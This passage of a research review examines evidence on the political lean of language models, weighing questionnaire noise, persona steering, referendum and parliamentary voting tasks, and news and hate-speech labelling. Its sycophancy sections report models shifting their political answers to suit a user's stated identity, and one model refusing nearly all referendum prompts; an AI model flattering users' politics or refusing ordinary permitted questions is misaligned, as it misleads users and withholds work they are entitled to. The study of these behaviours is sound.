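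Studies of other languages give mixed results. Chatterjee's team, working in 14 languages, found that changing the language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, with no simple divide between widely and less widely used languages. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports that liberal answers persist across languages but vary with language and framing. According to a summary by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues found that models were more centrist, or even right-wing and authoritarian, in a few languages, including Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian, while Weeber and colleagues found almost no differences among five Western European languages on voting-advice statements. The lean is not confined to English, but the evidence is weaker outside Western European languages.

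### One run or many

Six of the 12 studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed probably gave the model each prompt only once, with settings that made the answers partly random. A single run can easily misplace a model. According to Chatterjee's reconstruction, if a model answered the Political Compass entirely at random, its scores on the economic axis would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so roughly a third of its runs would land more than 2 points from the centre.

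Errors of this kind are as likely to fall on the right as on the left. If the scores of the 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested were pure noise around zero, all 26 would land on the economic left about once in 67 million attempts. Actual models also vary less than models answering at random would. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study, the largest standard deviation between runs was about 0.9 points, for GPT-3.5 in French, and most were below 0.5.

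Repeating one prompt measures only part of the uncertainty. Chatterjee divides the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard deviation, into two parts:

**total variance = answer uncertainty + prompt sensitivity**

Answer uncertainty comes from how the model spreads its probability over the four options when the prompt stays the same. Prompt sensitivity is how much the expected score changes from one prompt to another. Suppose a model's expected score is −2 with one prompt and −4 with another, and its answers have a variance of 1 under each. The answer uncertainty is 1, and the prompt sensitivity is also 1 because each expected score is one point from their average of −3. The total variance is 2, but a researcher who repeated only the first prompt would measure a variance of 1 and place the model at −2, one point too close to the centre.

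In the eight open-weight models, answer uncertainty was higher on the economic axis than on the social one. The economic axis has fewer statements, and each moves the score more than twice as far. But the economic scores were less sensitive to unexplained differences between prompts, and the total variance on the two axes was similar.

The balance between the two parts also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most probable answer, so repeated runs look stable. Chatterjee found that lowering the temperature left the total variance roughly unchanged for the larger models. Their answers became more sensitive to the prompt instead, especially in the Qwen models, because a tiny change in wording can change the answer when two options are almost equally probable. Röttger and colleagues ran all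 their experiments at a temperature of zero, which may have increased the differences they found between paraphrases.

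## Do models answer to suit the person they think is asking?

Sycophancy is more likely than errors of format and wording to skew different methods in the same direction, because those errors push some scores left and others right. Most studies ask models political questions without saying who is asking. If models assume the asker is left-leaning and adjust their answers to suit, questionnaires, essays and human ratings could all show a left lean for the same reason.

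### Changing only the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this idea in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a recurring survey of US adults. For the panel questions, they could check whether a model's answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents.

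In the first phase, the models had no information about the asker, and all six leaned left on all three instruments. Their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57–63% of the panel questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

The second phase used both quizzes and the 500 panel questions with the largest partisan gaps. Each model answered every question under six conditions. One had no introduction, and the other five began with a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same throughout. The two phases together produced 30,990 responses.

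| Stated asker | Panel questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's result with no stated asker |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was conservative, all six models gave answers closer to those of Republicans on most of the questions. Five of the six also moved right of centre on the Political Compass. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from −1.26 to 0.73 on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50, so it stayed left of centre.

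These models therefore lean politically on tests, but the lean is not fully stable. *Framing the Narrative* similarly reports that, on topics from three countries, ten models changed their stance in response to the user's stated ideology and to politically loaded terms and premises. *Political Plasticity* (2026) found that some models adapted to users' preferences as expected, while others adapted little or in counterintuitive ways.

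But the fact that models shift their answers towards users who say they are conservative doesn't show that they also tailor their default answers to someone. A model could have a left-wing disposition of its own and depart from it only for those users. Törnberg and Schimmel need further evidence about who the model assumes is asking by default, and they look for it first in the unequal effects of the two partisan introductions.

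### Why the progressive asker made less difference

On Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, introducing the asker as a conservative moved answers about eight times as far as introducing the asker as a progressive. They suggest that the default prompt already implies an asker who wants left-leaning answers, so describing the asker as progressive adds little.

The conservative introduction had the larger effect in all six models, but the factor of eight is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The researchers later repeated the main conditions to check for random variation. Averaged over four runs, the conservative introduction moved the models 0.15 units away from Democratic respondents, while the progressive one brought them no closer.

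A model's distance from Democrats can also fail to show a move to the left. Suppose half of Democrats choose option 1, the most left-wing, and half choose option 2. A model that switches from option 2 to option 1 has moved left, but its average distance from Democrats stays at half a step.

The effects of the two introductions look more balanced when measured by the share of questions on which a model is closer to Democrats. The progressive introduction raised that share from 70–77% to 85–93%, and the conservative introduction lowered it to 14–43%. Each moved the share a large part of the way to its limit of 100% or 0%, so much of the asymmetry comes from how little room the models had to move further left.

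Törnberg and Schimmel accept that their data fit such a ceiling. They argue mainly against another explanation, that training has made models resist conservative cues. But a ceiling would produce the asymmetry whether the default lean came from an imagined asker or from the model itself.

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, found a similar asymmetry without describing the person asking. They told seven models to adopt political personas and gave them a 70-item questionnaire with scales from 0 to 100. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points on average, and the most extreme left-wing one moved them 38. The right-wing persona moved them further because most of them started on the left. They still ended up closer to the left-wing extreme under the left-wing persona (8 points away on average) than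 to the right-wing extreme under the right-wing persona (11 points).

### Accommodation or obedience?

A model might also take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an implied instruction to give a conservative answer. The result would then not be evidence about the default prompt, which contains no such instruction. Törnberg and Schimmel think instruction-following almost certainly contributes, but they give two reasons to doubt that it explains everything.

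One piece of evidence that models suit their answers to the asker is a correlation of 0.80 between how far left a model leans by default and how far right it shifts for a conservative asker. The researchers argue that if models were merely following instructions, the ones that lean furthest left should have shifted least, but they shifted most.

An obedient model, however, would end up in a conservative position wherever it started. Suppose three models start at −3, −2 and −1 and all obey by moving to 2. They move 5, 4 and 3 points, so the most left-wing model moves furthest and default lean correlates perfectly with the shift. Some of the correlation comes from arithmetic alone, because the shift is the difference between the default score and the new one. If the two scores were unrelated but equally spread out, the expected correlation between default lean and shift would still be about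 0.71.

The sample is also only six models, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.98. Törnberg and Schimmel publish each model's results for the 30 most partisan questions, which allows a check that doesn't use the difference score. On these questions, models that were closer to Democrats by default tended to be further from them with a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.55. But six unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least this strong about a quarter of the time.

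Their other reason is that models expect the default asker to want a Democratic answer. The strength of this reason depends on how much we can trust models' reports about askers.

A less prominent condition in the same experiment is better evidence for accommodation. The asker was introduced as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who was studying policy attitudes. The models moved noticeably to the right, though less than they did for the conservative Republican. This shift is harder to explain as obedience to an implied instruction, because the introduction doesn't ask for a conservative's view.

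An earlier German experiment suggests that models are following instructions rather than flattering the user. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) gave six commercial models 418 statements from the voting-advice application Wahl-O-Mat. Some prompts introduced the user as a politician ("I am", followed by a name and details), and others told the model to play the politician ("You are"). When the user was introduced as Friedrich Merz, who led the centre-right CDU/CSU in parliament, agreement with his party rose by 8.7 percentage points. The researchers expected the models to keep part of their usual position with "I am" prompts and to abandon it with "You are" prompts, but they found no notable difference. They therefore prefer to call the effect personalization rather than sycophancy.

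### A user's identity and a user's opinion

In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the asker stated only an identity, but users also state opinions. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues measured the effects of identity and opinion separately in 13 models.

One study used 450 policy dilemmas, each written as a short news item with evidence for both sides. One item reported that stricter air-quality rules had brought more investment in renewable energy but higher costs for manufacturers. Thirteen models commented on each item in up to 200 words. In some prompts, the user belonged to one of nine political groups described by Pew. In others, the user gave a left-wing or right-wing opinion without revealing an identity. Some prompts included both, and some neither. Three models, two of them among the 13, graded the comments from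 −10 (left) to 10 (right).

A user's identity alone moved all 13 models towards the position they associated with that user's group. The researchers measured each model's susceptibility as the gap between its average shifts for right-wing and left-wing users. For identity, this gap ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5.

The models most susceptible to the user's identity were often the least susceptible to the user's stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 4.6 points for identity but 10.3 for opinions. Kimi moved away from stated opinions, with a gap of −5.2. A test that used only opinions would not have shown how strongly Kimi responds to the user's identity.

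The effects of identity and opinion weren't additive. When users gave both, the average shift ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points across models, while the sum of the separate shifts ranged from 6.6 to 10.5. When the two conflicted, identity sometimes had the larger effect. For example, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right when a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-wing opinion. This figure is less certain than the results for identity alone, because the graders agreed less about responses to prompts with both signals. Their average ratings of 100 such responses correlated at 0.63 with human ratings.

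The study also bears on whether models treat a user's identity as a role to play. In one experiment, five models received both a political persona and information about the user. The persona affected a model's initial answers but accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user information then shifted them. If a user's identity worked only by giving the model a role, models that already had a role should have shifted less. Fu and colleagues' result therefore weakens the case for obedience from the German experiment, which used older models.

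Neither experiment rules out the possibility that the models were following a milder kind of instruction. Fu and colleagues told the models they were writing an analysis for a user with a particular background, which invited them to tailor the answer. The background described the group's politics as well as naming the group. The models would probably react less to a passing remark about the user's job or home town.

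Still, the study finds that the asker's identity affects free writing as well as multiple-choice answers, so accommodation could affect several methods at once. It also suggests that the effect would differ between models. If models lean by default because they accommodate an imagined asker, those that barely respond to identity should lean less. The study doesn't test this prediction because it concentrates on shifts from the default rather than the default positions.

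### How two studies can divide the variance in opposite ways

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much of the variation in political scores comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

In Sakhawat and colleagues' experiment with seven models and ten opening lines, the choice of model explained 90–98% of the variance, while the opening line explained less than 2%. Bućan and colleagues collected 63,700 responses from seven models, using 12 political personas and a default prompt. The choice of persona, or of no persona, explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis, while the choice of model explained less than 3% on either. Differences in how the models responded to particular personas explained a further 5–8%.

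Both results can be true of the same models. The table gives invented scores for two models, where negative numbers mean left.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Progressive persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3 | −2.5 | −7 | 5 |
| Model B | −5 | −4.5 | −9 | 3 |

Model B is two points to the left of Model A in every column, so each model's average is one point from the overall average. This contributes a variance of 1 in each experiment.

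A researcher who uses only the two wordings finds that they differ by half a point. Each is a quarter of a point from their average, so the wording contributes a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625. The model's share of the total variance is 1 / 1.0625, or 94%.

A researcher who uses only the two personas finds that they differ by 12 points, which contributes a variance of 6² = 36. The model's share of the variance is now 1 / 37, or about 3%, even though the difference between the models hasn't changed.

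Bućan and colleagues explain the conflict in a similar way. Sakhawat's team changed the wording and kept the persona fixed, while Bućan's team did the reverse. Bućan's team acknowledge that personas account for a large share of the variance partly because they chose personas from across the political range. They deny that their design also contributed to the small share for models, since a model whose answers didn't change with the persona would have made that share larger. But the invented example suggests that the design did contribute, because any set of extreme personas adds so much variance that ordinary differences between models look tiny.

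The personas were much stronger than anything most users would write. Each took up 70 to 250 words of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and told the model what it believed. One made it a "Hardline Social Authoritarian". The length of the personas didn't cause the effect. A neutral persona of similar length moved DeepSeek's scores by only 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four most extreme political personas.

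The personas also made models choose the neutral option less often. Models chose it for 38% of their answers without a persona, but for only 2% with the most radical left-wing persona. This experiment measures how far an operator can steer a model, not how far a model adjusts to its user.

Like the correlations between questionnaires, neither share measures whether models lean left, because adding 10 points to every score in the table would not change any of the shares.

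### Who is the default asker?

To explain the default lean as accommodation, we need to know who models assume is asking when the prompt doesn't say. On the 30 most partisan panel questions, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the six models which answer the asker wanted to hear, then asked for the model's own answer. With no stated asker, the models named the option most typical of Democrats as the wanted answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

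In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to describe who was probably asking. In 94% of 353 descriptions, the asker was a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. The models usually gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that people often think of academics as left-leaning, so a model might give left-leaning answers to suit an academic.

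But the models rated this person close to the political center, at an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). That rating doesn't explain very well why they predicted that the asker would want Democratic answers on three quarters of partisan questions.

A model's own lean could also shape what it reports the asker wants to hear, rather than the reverse. If it treats an answer as correct, it may report that the asker wants that answer because people usually want correct answers. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these reports as evidence of how models interpret the prompt, not of what determines their answers.

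A small follow-up experiment is more informative because it replaced the supposed academic with an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree filling in a mail survey. The table shows how far each introduction moved the models' answers on the same 30 questions. Positive numbers mean the answers moved further from those of Democratic respondents.

| Stated asker | Average change from the default |
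|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | −0.07 |
| Student | −0.01 |
| Retiree | 0.03 |
| Ordinary American | 0.04 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.47 |

When the asker was a retiree, the default lean changed on average less than a tenth as much as it did for a conservative Republican. It should have shrunk considerably if it were mainly an attempt to please a left-leaning academic. Of the models, GPT-5 shifted most for the ordinary American, but only about a fifth as much as it did for the conservative.

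The experiment is limited because it used only 30 questions, with two answers from each model for each introduction, and because two of the three introductions still mentioned a survey. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the small moves to the right could mean the default prompt is slightly left of a nonpartisan midpoint, or that "retiree" and "ordinary American" sound slightly conservative. Either way, the results suggest that the lean extends beyond the academic setting.

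### Could accommodation tilt every method?

The evidence from free writing also counts against the idea that models skew their answers to suit an academic they think is asking. Models identified the default asker as a researcher mainly because of the multiple-choice format, which requests for essays and poems don't have. IssueBench took its requests from real users, yet the models it tested were much closer to Democratic than to Republican opinion.

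This objection might not rule out a broader form of accommodation. Models might answer as if everyone wants left-leaning answers unless there is some sign that the person is conservative. This tendency would affect questionnaires, free writing and human ratings, because their prompts rarely identify the asker as conservative. It would also fit the small effects of the student and the retiree.

But an assumption this general would be hard to distinguish from a left-wing disposition, since both would produce left-leaning answers for everyone who doesn't seem conservative. The assumption would still count as part of s in a claim that models have a stable lean. A claim about how models lean in actual use depends on how often users reveal their politics.

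The effect on the average depends on how many users declare their politics. At the midpoints of the ranges in Törnberg and Schimmel's main results, models answer closer to Democrats on about 89% of questions for progressive askers, 74% for unidentified askers and 29% for conservative askers. By a rough calculation, the average would be 59% if half of all users declared themselves progressive and half conservative. If only a tenth declared themselves progressive, a tenth conservative and the rest didn't identify themselves, it would be about 71%, close to the 74% for unidentified askers.

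Real users may also shift a model's answers less in ordinary use than by explicitly stating their politics. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's study of people's own ChatGPT accounts, answers shifted only slightly towards the user's party when the model could draw on earlier conversations. A model's lean can reverse to suit someone who says they are conservative, but there is much weaker evidence that this kind of accommodation creates the lean for everyone else.

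## Does the questionnaire lean carry over to concrete decisions and tasks?

People ask chatbots to do things like explain a ballot measure or sort the news. A model's answers to a questionnaire of 62 general statements matter to them only if those answers predict what the model does outside the test, a property called predictive validity. Barmettler tested this by giving the same models a Swiss questionnaire and a set of real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but not on the referendums.

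### One country, two instruments

The questionnaire was Smartvote, the voting-advice application for Switzerland's 2023 election. A typical question is whether the country should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, with the options yes, rather yes, rather no and no. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of members of parliament from six parties. From left to right, the parties are the Social Democrats (SP), the Greens, the Green Liberals (GLP), Die Mitte ("the Centre"), the Liberals (FDP) and the SVP.

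The models generally agreed most with the SP and the Greens and least with the SVP. They were significantly left of centre in 9 of 13 policy areas. The exceptions were security, foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and the media.

For the second instrument, Barmettler used 48 federal referendums from March 2021 to March 2026. He gave nine leading models the title and date of each vote, with text from the government's official booklet, and required a yes or no answer. The main analysis used only the booklet's short summary, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of these prompts, leaving eight models. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations.

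For each model, he then correlated the parties' left-to-right order with the model's agreement with them. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement falls with every step to the right. The average for the eight models was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums.

The positive figure doesn't mean the models sided with the far right. A model that agreed most with Die Mitte, followed by the FDP, the GLP, the Greens, the SVP and the SP, would have a correlation of 0.37. The actual results were similar, with five of the eight models agreeing most with Die Mitte. On Smartvote, the models had agreed with the SP 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the SP.

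All eight models moved in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight models. But this test treats the models as the sample, and every model voted on the same 48 proposals, so a different set of proposals could have moved all eight together.

The change from four answer options to two is an unlikely explanation. Smartvote agreement depends on the squared distance between two answers, so "rather yes" against "rather no" counts only a quarter as much as "yes" against "no". This favours centrist parties, whose members give more moderate answers. A yes-or-no vote removes that advantage, so it should have lowered agreement with centrist parties most. Instead, agreement fell by 37 points with the SP and by only 6 with the FDP.

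Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but back away from them when a proposal spells out the trade-offs. His data don't support this well. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, whereas the short referendum summaries did not. When longer extracts from the booklet added the arguments, the models mostly kept their answers, with 81–96% consistency across the three versions. One Smartvote item, a minimum wage of 4,000 francs, is also about as concrete as many referendum proposals. The choice of topics may matter more, since Smartvote's designers select its questions, while the referendum list depends on which proposals reach the ballot.

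### How voting no can look like moving right

The table shows how the eight models voted. The first two columns of figures are for the short summaries in German.

| Model | Voted yes | Matched the actual result | Same answer in all four national languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 85% | 83% |
| Command A | 50% | 79% | 77% |
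| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 73% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 71% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 70% | 81% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 60% | 83% |

Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where "yes" was the progressive answer and 94% of those where it was the conservative answer. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%, respectively. Barmettler calls this change-aversion, a preference for leaving things as they are, whichever side wants change.

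Change-aversion can look like a move to the right. Suppose a left-wing party and a centre-right party both support three of ten proposals and both oppose another three, and only the left-wing party supports the remaining four. A model with left-wing views agrees with the left-wing party on all ten and with the centre-right party on six. If the model starts rejecting everything, it agrees with the left-wing party on three and with the centre-right party on seven. It now seems centre-right only because the centre-right party opposes more of the proposals.

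Barmettler notes that Switzerland's left-wing parties recommend change more often, so this effect probably accounts for some of the shift. But it applies mainly to Grok and Mistral. The other six models voted yes on 45–65% of the proposals, and none differed significantly from half. His comparison of language models to cautious civil servants therefore fits Grok and Mistral much better than the other six.

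Mistral and Grok may not be averse to change, either. A "no" in these referendums usually meant keeping the current law, so a dislike of change would produce much the same votes as a habit of answering "no". Braun found such a habit in models answering English legal questions. Mistral's results in other languages suggest that it has one too. It voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. The Romansh figure is based on only about 28 answers because Mistral often refused, but a real preference for existing law shouldn't weaken so much when the language changes. Grok voted yes on no more than 17% of the proposals in any language, so aversion to change describes it better. But it voted yes so rarely that its votes could hardly show a lean in either direction.

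### Could the models have remembered the results?

Most of the referendums took place before the models came out, and the prompts gave the title and date of each one, so a model could have learned the results from news coverage in its training data. GPT-5.4 matched 47 of the 48 results, including 12 of the 13 in which the winning side got 55% of the vote or less. Moderate political views alone would be unlikely to produce so many matches.

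Barmettler checked whether the models had memorized vote results by comparing votes from before and after each model's release. Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, and Llama matched 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop was significant, but only eight votes came after each model's release. Even if Llama's rate had halved to 37.5%, the difference would not have been significant. GPT-5.4, the model most likely to have memorized the results, is too new for this comparison.

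A model that remembers every result and always votes for the winning side agrees with each party exactly as often as that party wins, so it will look centrist if centrist parties win most often. Barmettler is therefore mistaken to argue that even perfect memory couldn't explain why the models agreed with centrist parties, on the grounds that knowing a result doesn't determine which party's recommendation a vote will match.

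Centrist parties have been on the winning side of Swiss referendums more often than parties at either end of the spectrum. The Green Liberals, for example, took a side on 46 of the 48 votes in the study and won 33, or 72%, according to GLP Schweiz's *Parolenspiegel* (2026), the party's list of its recommendations and the results. Because GPT-5.4 departed from the actual results only once, it must have agreed with the Green Liberals on 32 to 34 of those 46 votes. The same reasoning applies to every other party, so GPT-5.4's apparent politics almost entirely reflect how often each party won. A full check would require the success rates of all six parties on these votes.

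Memory of the results doesn't explain every model's answers. DeepSeek matched only 70% of the results but followed Die Mitte's recommendation 88% of the time and the government's 89%. Barmettler takes the similarity of these two figures as a sign of centrism rather than deference to authority. But if Die Mitte and the government usually recommend the same thing, the figures will be similar whichever one the model follows.

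The centrist result therefore seems to have different causes in different models. GPT-5.4 and Claude may have recalled the referendum results, DeepSeek may have followed the government, and Grok and Mistral mostly answered no. Any of these could hide a left lean without removing it. The referendums show that the lean doesn't appear in every concrete decision, but they are weak evidence that these models have no lean on such questions.

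### Predicting which model leans further

Barmettler also tested whether the models furthest left on Smartvote voted furthest left in the referendums, and found no relation. He measured a model's direction in the referendums as its agreement with the SP minus its agreement with the SVP. The correlation between this measure and the model's Smartvote position was −0.25 (p = 0.55).

With eight models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. The models were also very similar on Smartvote. On the main left-right axis, the 66 models varied less than the members of parliament did in four of the six parties. When models differ so little, small errors in either measure can easily change their order.

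Even a true correlation of zero wouldn't show that the lean had disappeared, because this correlation, like those between questionnaires, reflects only differences between models. Suppose three models score 4, 5 and 6 points left of centre on a questionnaire and then vote with the left on 71%, 70% and 71% of proposals. The questionnaire doesn't predict which model votes furthest left, but all three lean left both times. The evidence about the tested models' average lean comes from the change in their average agreement with the parties, which may partly reflect memorized results.

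### Votes in other parliaments

Chen and Elderson Nosti found a left lean on a similar task. They asked models to vote for or against 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. The prompts contained only the clauses that called for action, without the persuasive preamble. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right ones.

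This is evidence that the lean is not limited to abstract questionnaires. An unlucky selection is also less likely with thousands of motions than with 48 referendums. But the models were small or old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Barmettler's referendum experiment used none of these models, so the different results could come from the models, the countries or the tasks.

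A tendency to say yes could also contribute if left-wing parties support more of the motions than right-wing parties do, as with the statements in voting-advice questionnaires.

The models looked less left-wing on a map based on experts' ratings of the parties. Using the Dutch votes, Chen and Elderson Nosti placed them near the middle of the economic scale, at about 4 to 6 on a range from 0 (left) to 10 (right). On the social scale, the models scored about 5 to 6, near two moderate Christian parties, while the most progressive parties scored 1 to 2. These positions may understate the lean, because a model that votes inconsistently tends to land near the middle.

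Another experiment by Chen and Elderson Nosti removes the effect of a model's habit of saying yes or no. They presented each motion again with the name of a party that had supposedly proposed it, and measured how much support changed. If a model backed 600 of 1,000 motions without a party name and 500 of the same motions when they were attributed to a certain party, its score for that party would be −10. Many of the models supported motions less when they were attributed to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini's support fell strongly in all three countries.

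The text of the motion stayed the same, so a general tendency to agree can't explain this difference between parties. The bias is against parties rather than policies, although a model may also use a party's name to infer what a vaguely worded motion is likely to mean in practice. The exceptions included Mistral 7B, which became less supportive for nearly all the Norwegian parties, and Llama 2 7B, which often became more supportive whichever party was named.

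### Predicting someone else's vote

In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) tested how well five models could simulate the votes of European Parliament members after reading their debate speeches. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right when it wasn't given the speaker's political group.

| Political group | Position | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|
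| The Left | Far left | 75% |
| Greens | Left | 66% |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | 88% |
| Renew Europe | Liberal centre | 88% |
| European People's Party | Centre-right | 83% |
| Conservatives and Reformists | Right | 84% |
| Identity and Democracy | Far right | 86% |

Yang and colleagues describe the results for the five models as a left-centrist bias, but their figures don't clearly show one. If we average the three groups on each side of Renew, GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Mistral were all 7 to 9 points more accurate for the right. Llama 3.2 was about equally accurate for both sides.

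Accuracy is also a poor measure of a model's own lean. A model can predict a far-right member's vote correctly because the speech makes the member's position obvious, and Yang and colleagues suggest that far-right speeches may be more direct. The study therefore doesn't show a left lean, but it wasn't designed to test how the models themselves would vote.

In another test, Yang and colleagues removed the speeches and gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 only the debate topic and the speaker's gender. Both models voted "for" almost every time. In Barmettler's study, Grok and Mistral tended to vote against, so models don't have one fixed preference for yes or no across voting tasks. A voting study's results can depend on whether its prompts lead models to vote for or against, and on which parties tend to vote the same way.

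Legislative tasks can also be realistic without measuring political lean. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) had six models write justifications for 15 Romanian bills and scored how closely they matched the official ones. They argue that models' ignorance of the local context is a greater risk for legislators than a stable ideological bias. The scores support the concern about ignorance, but they don't measure ideological bias, because a justification can closely match the official one whether the bill is left-wing or right-wing.

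### Labelling the news

A left-leaning model might also treat left-wing and right-wing material differently when classifying it. Sakhawat and colleagues asked the 26 models that completed their three questionnaires to label 1,063 news articles on a seven-step scale from far left (−3) to far right (3), based on each article's headline and opening paragraph. The researchers compared these labels with ratings from Ground News, which combines several organisations' assessments of news outlets.

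On average, the models placed articles 0.26 steps further left than Ground News did. We would expect the opposite from models that treat their own left-wing position as the centre, because neutral articles would look right-wing to them. Ground News's ratings are for whole outlets, so part of the difference could come from articles that don't match their outlet's usual slant.

The models were much better at identifying far-left articles than far-right ones. This difference isn't clear evidence of a left lean, because such a lean could make far-right articles seem either more ordinary or more extreme.

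Sakhawat and colleagues then tested whether questionnaire scores predicted three kinds of error. A model's economic score on the Political Compass was unrelated to its errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.855), and two of its 8Values scores didn't significantly predict how far it misplaced centrist articles. Models with more progressive SapplyValues scores tended to have a smaller gap between their errors on far-right and far-left articles, and this result came closest to significance (p = 0.066).

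With 26 models, a simple correlation has to be stronger than about 0.39 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. Like Barmettler's correlation, these tests also compare models with one another, so they can't show whether a lean common to all the models affected their labels. Labelling also doesn't require a model to take a side, just as a left-wing editor and a right-wing editor may agree about which newspaper is conservative.

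### Moving the score on purpose

Chatterjee's team ran a stronger test of whether a model's questionnaire position affects what it does on other tasks. They gave the same models political personas to change their positions, rather than relying on the small natural differences between models. With no persona, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis of the Political Compass. A free-market persona moved its score to 6.94, and a Marxist one moved it to −7.42.

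The eight open-weight models then judged whether each of 13,320 texts was hate speech against a particular group. The texts covered ten groups, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each. The researchers measured how much each feature of the prompt changed the probability that a model assigned to "hate". The political position, the wording of the persona and the surrounding context each had an effect with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.14. The models' uncertainty about individual texts was larger, at 0.20 to 0.37.

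The persona effects were statistically significant but modest, given that similar personas could move a questionnaire score across most of its range. A large difference on the Political Compass therefore doesn't imply a similarly large one in content moderation.

The results without a persona don't show an obvious left lean either. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models were best at separating hateful from harmless texts about LGBTQ+ people (0.69) and Christians (0.67). They were worst for women (0.57) and Black people (0.58), followed by Muslims and white people (both 0.59). If the models were protecting the groups that the left is more concerned about, they should not score near their best on Christians and near their worst on Black people. But the measure reflects how well a model ranks texts, not how readily it calls them hateful, so it could miss a model that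 was too quick to flag criticism of certain groups.

Personas also affected a second task, in which models judged whether a debate topic expressed a positive or negative view of its subject. The models matched the reference labels most closely when they had no persona or a centrist one. Partisan personas can therefore make a model less accurate, but this test included only 30 topics, five of them economic.

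## How much does agreement between imperfect methods prove?

Most questionnaires, most studies of free writing and a large panel of human readers have placed language models left of centre, but each method has known faults. Social scientists call it triangulation when they use several methods to answer one question because they don't fully trust any of them. How much the agreement proves depends on how likely the methods would be to agree if the models had no lean.

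### The case for using several methods

Campbell and Fiske treated the independence of two methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between nearly identical methods shows only that the measurement is repeatable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. Giving a model the Political Compass twice is close to the first case, and comparing its score with readers' ratings of its prose is much closer to the second.

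Campbell and Fiske also warned that an error common to two methods raises all the correlations between them. Researchers can then hope only for what the pair called relative validity, which is agreement about a trait beyond what the shared error produces.

Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, show that using several methods can help even when most of them are worthless. Their model is based on the work of W. E. B. Du Bois, who in the 1890s estimated the incomes of Black households in Philadelphia from four doubtful sources, including the families' own estimates, their occupations and the look of their homes. Suppose a question has four possible answers and a researcher has three methods, one of which is always right while the other two give random answers. The researcher doesn't know which is which. A researcher who picks one method at random and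 trusts it is right 8 times in 16. One who takes the most common answer, and chooses at random after a tie, is right 9 times in 16.

The advantage grows if every method is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With enough such methods, the most common answer is almost certain to be right.

These results assume that the methods err independently. Heesen and colleagues leave open how much correlation would cancel the advantage. They suggest counting two methods as one if they almost always give the same answer. That rule is hard to apply here, because two political tests would also give the same answer if both were accurate.

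### How many tests are eleven tests?

Suppose *k* tests have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two tests correlate at *r*. The average of the tests is then only as precise as the average of this many independent tests:

**k / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

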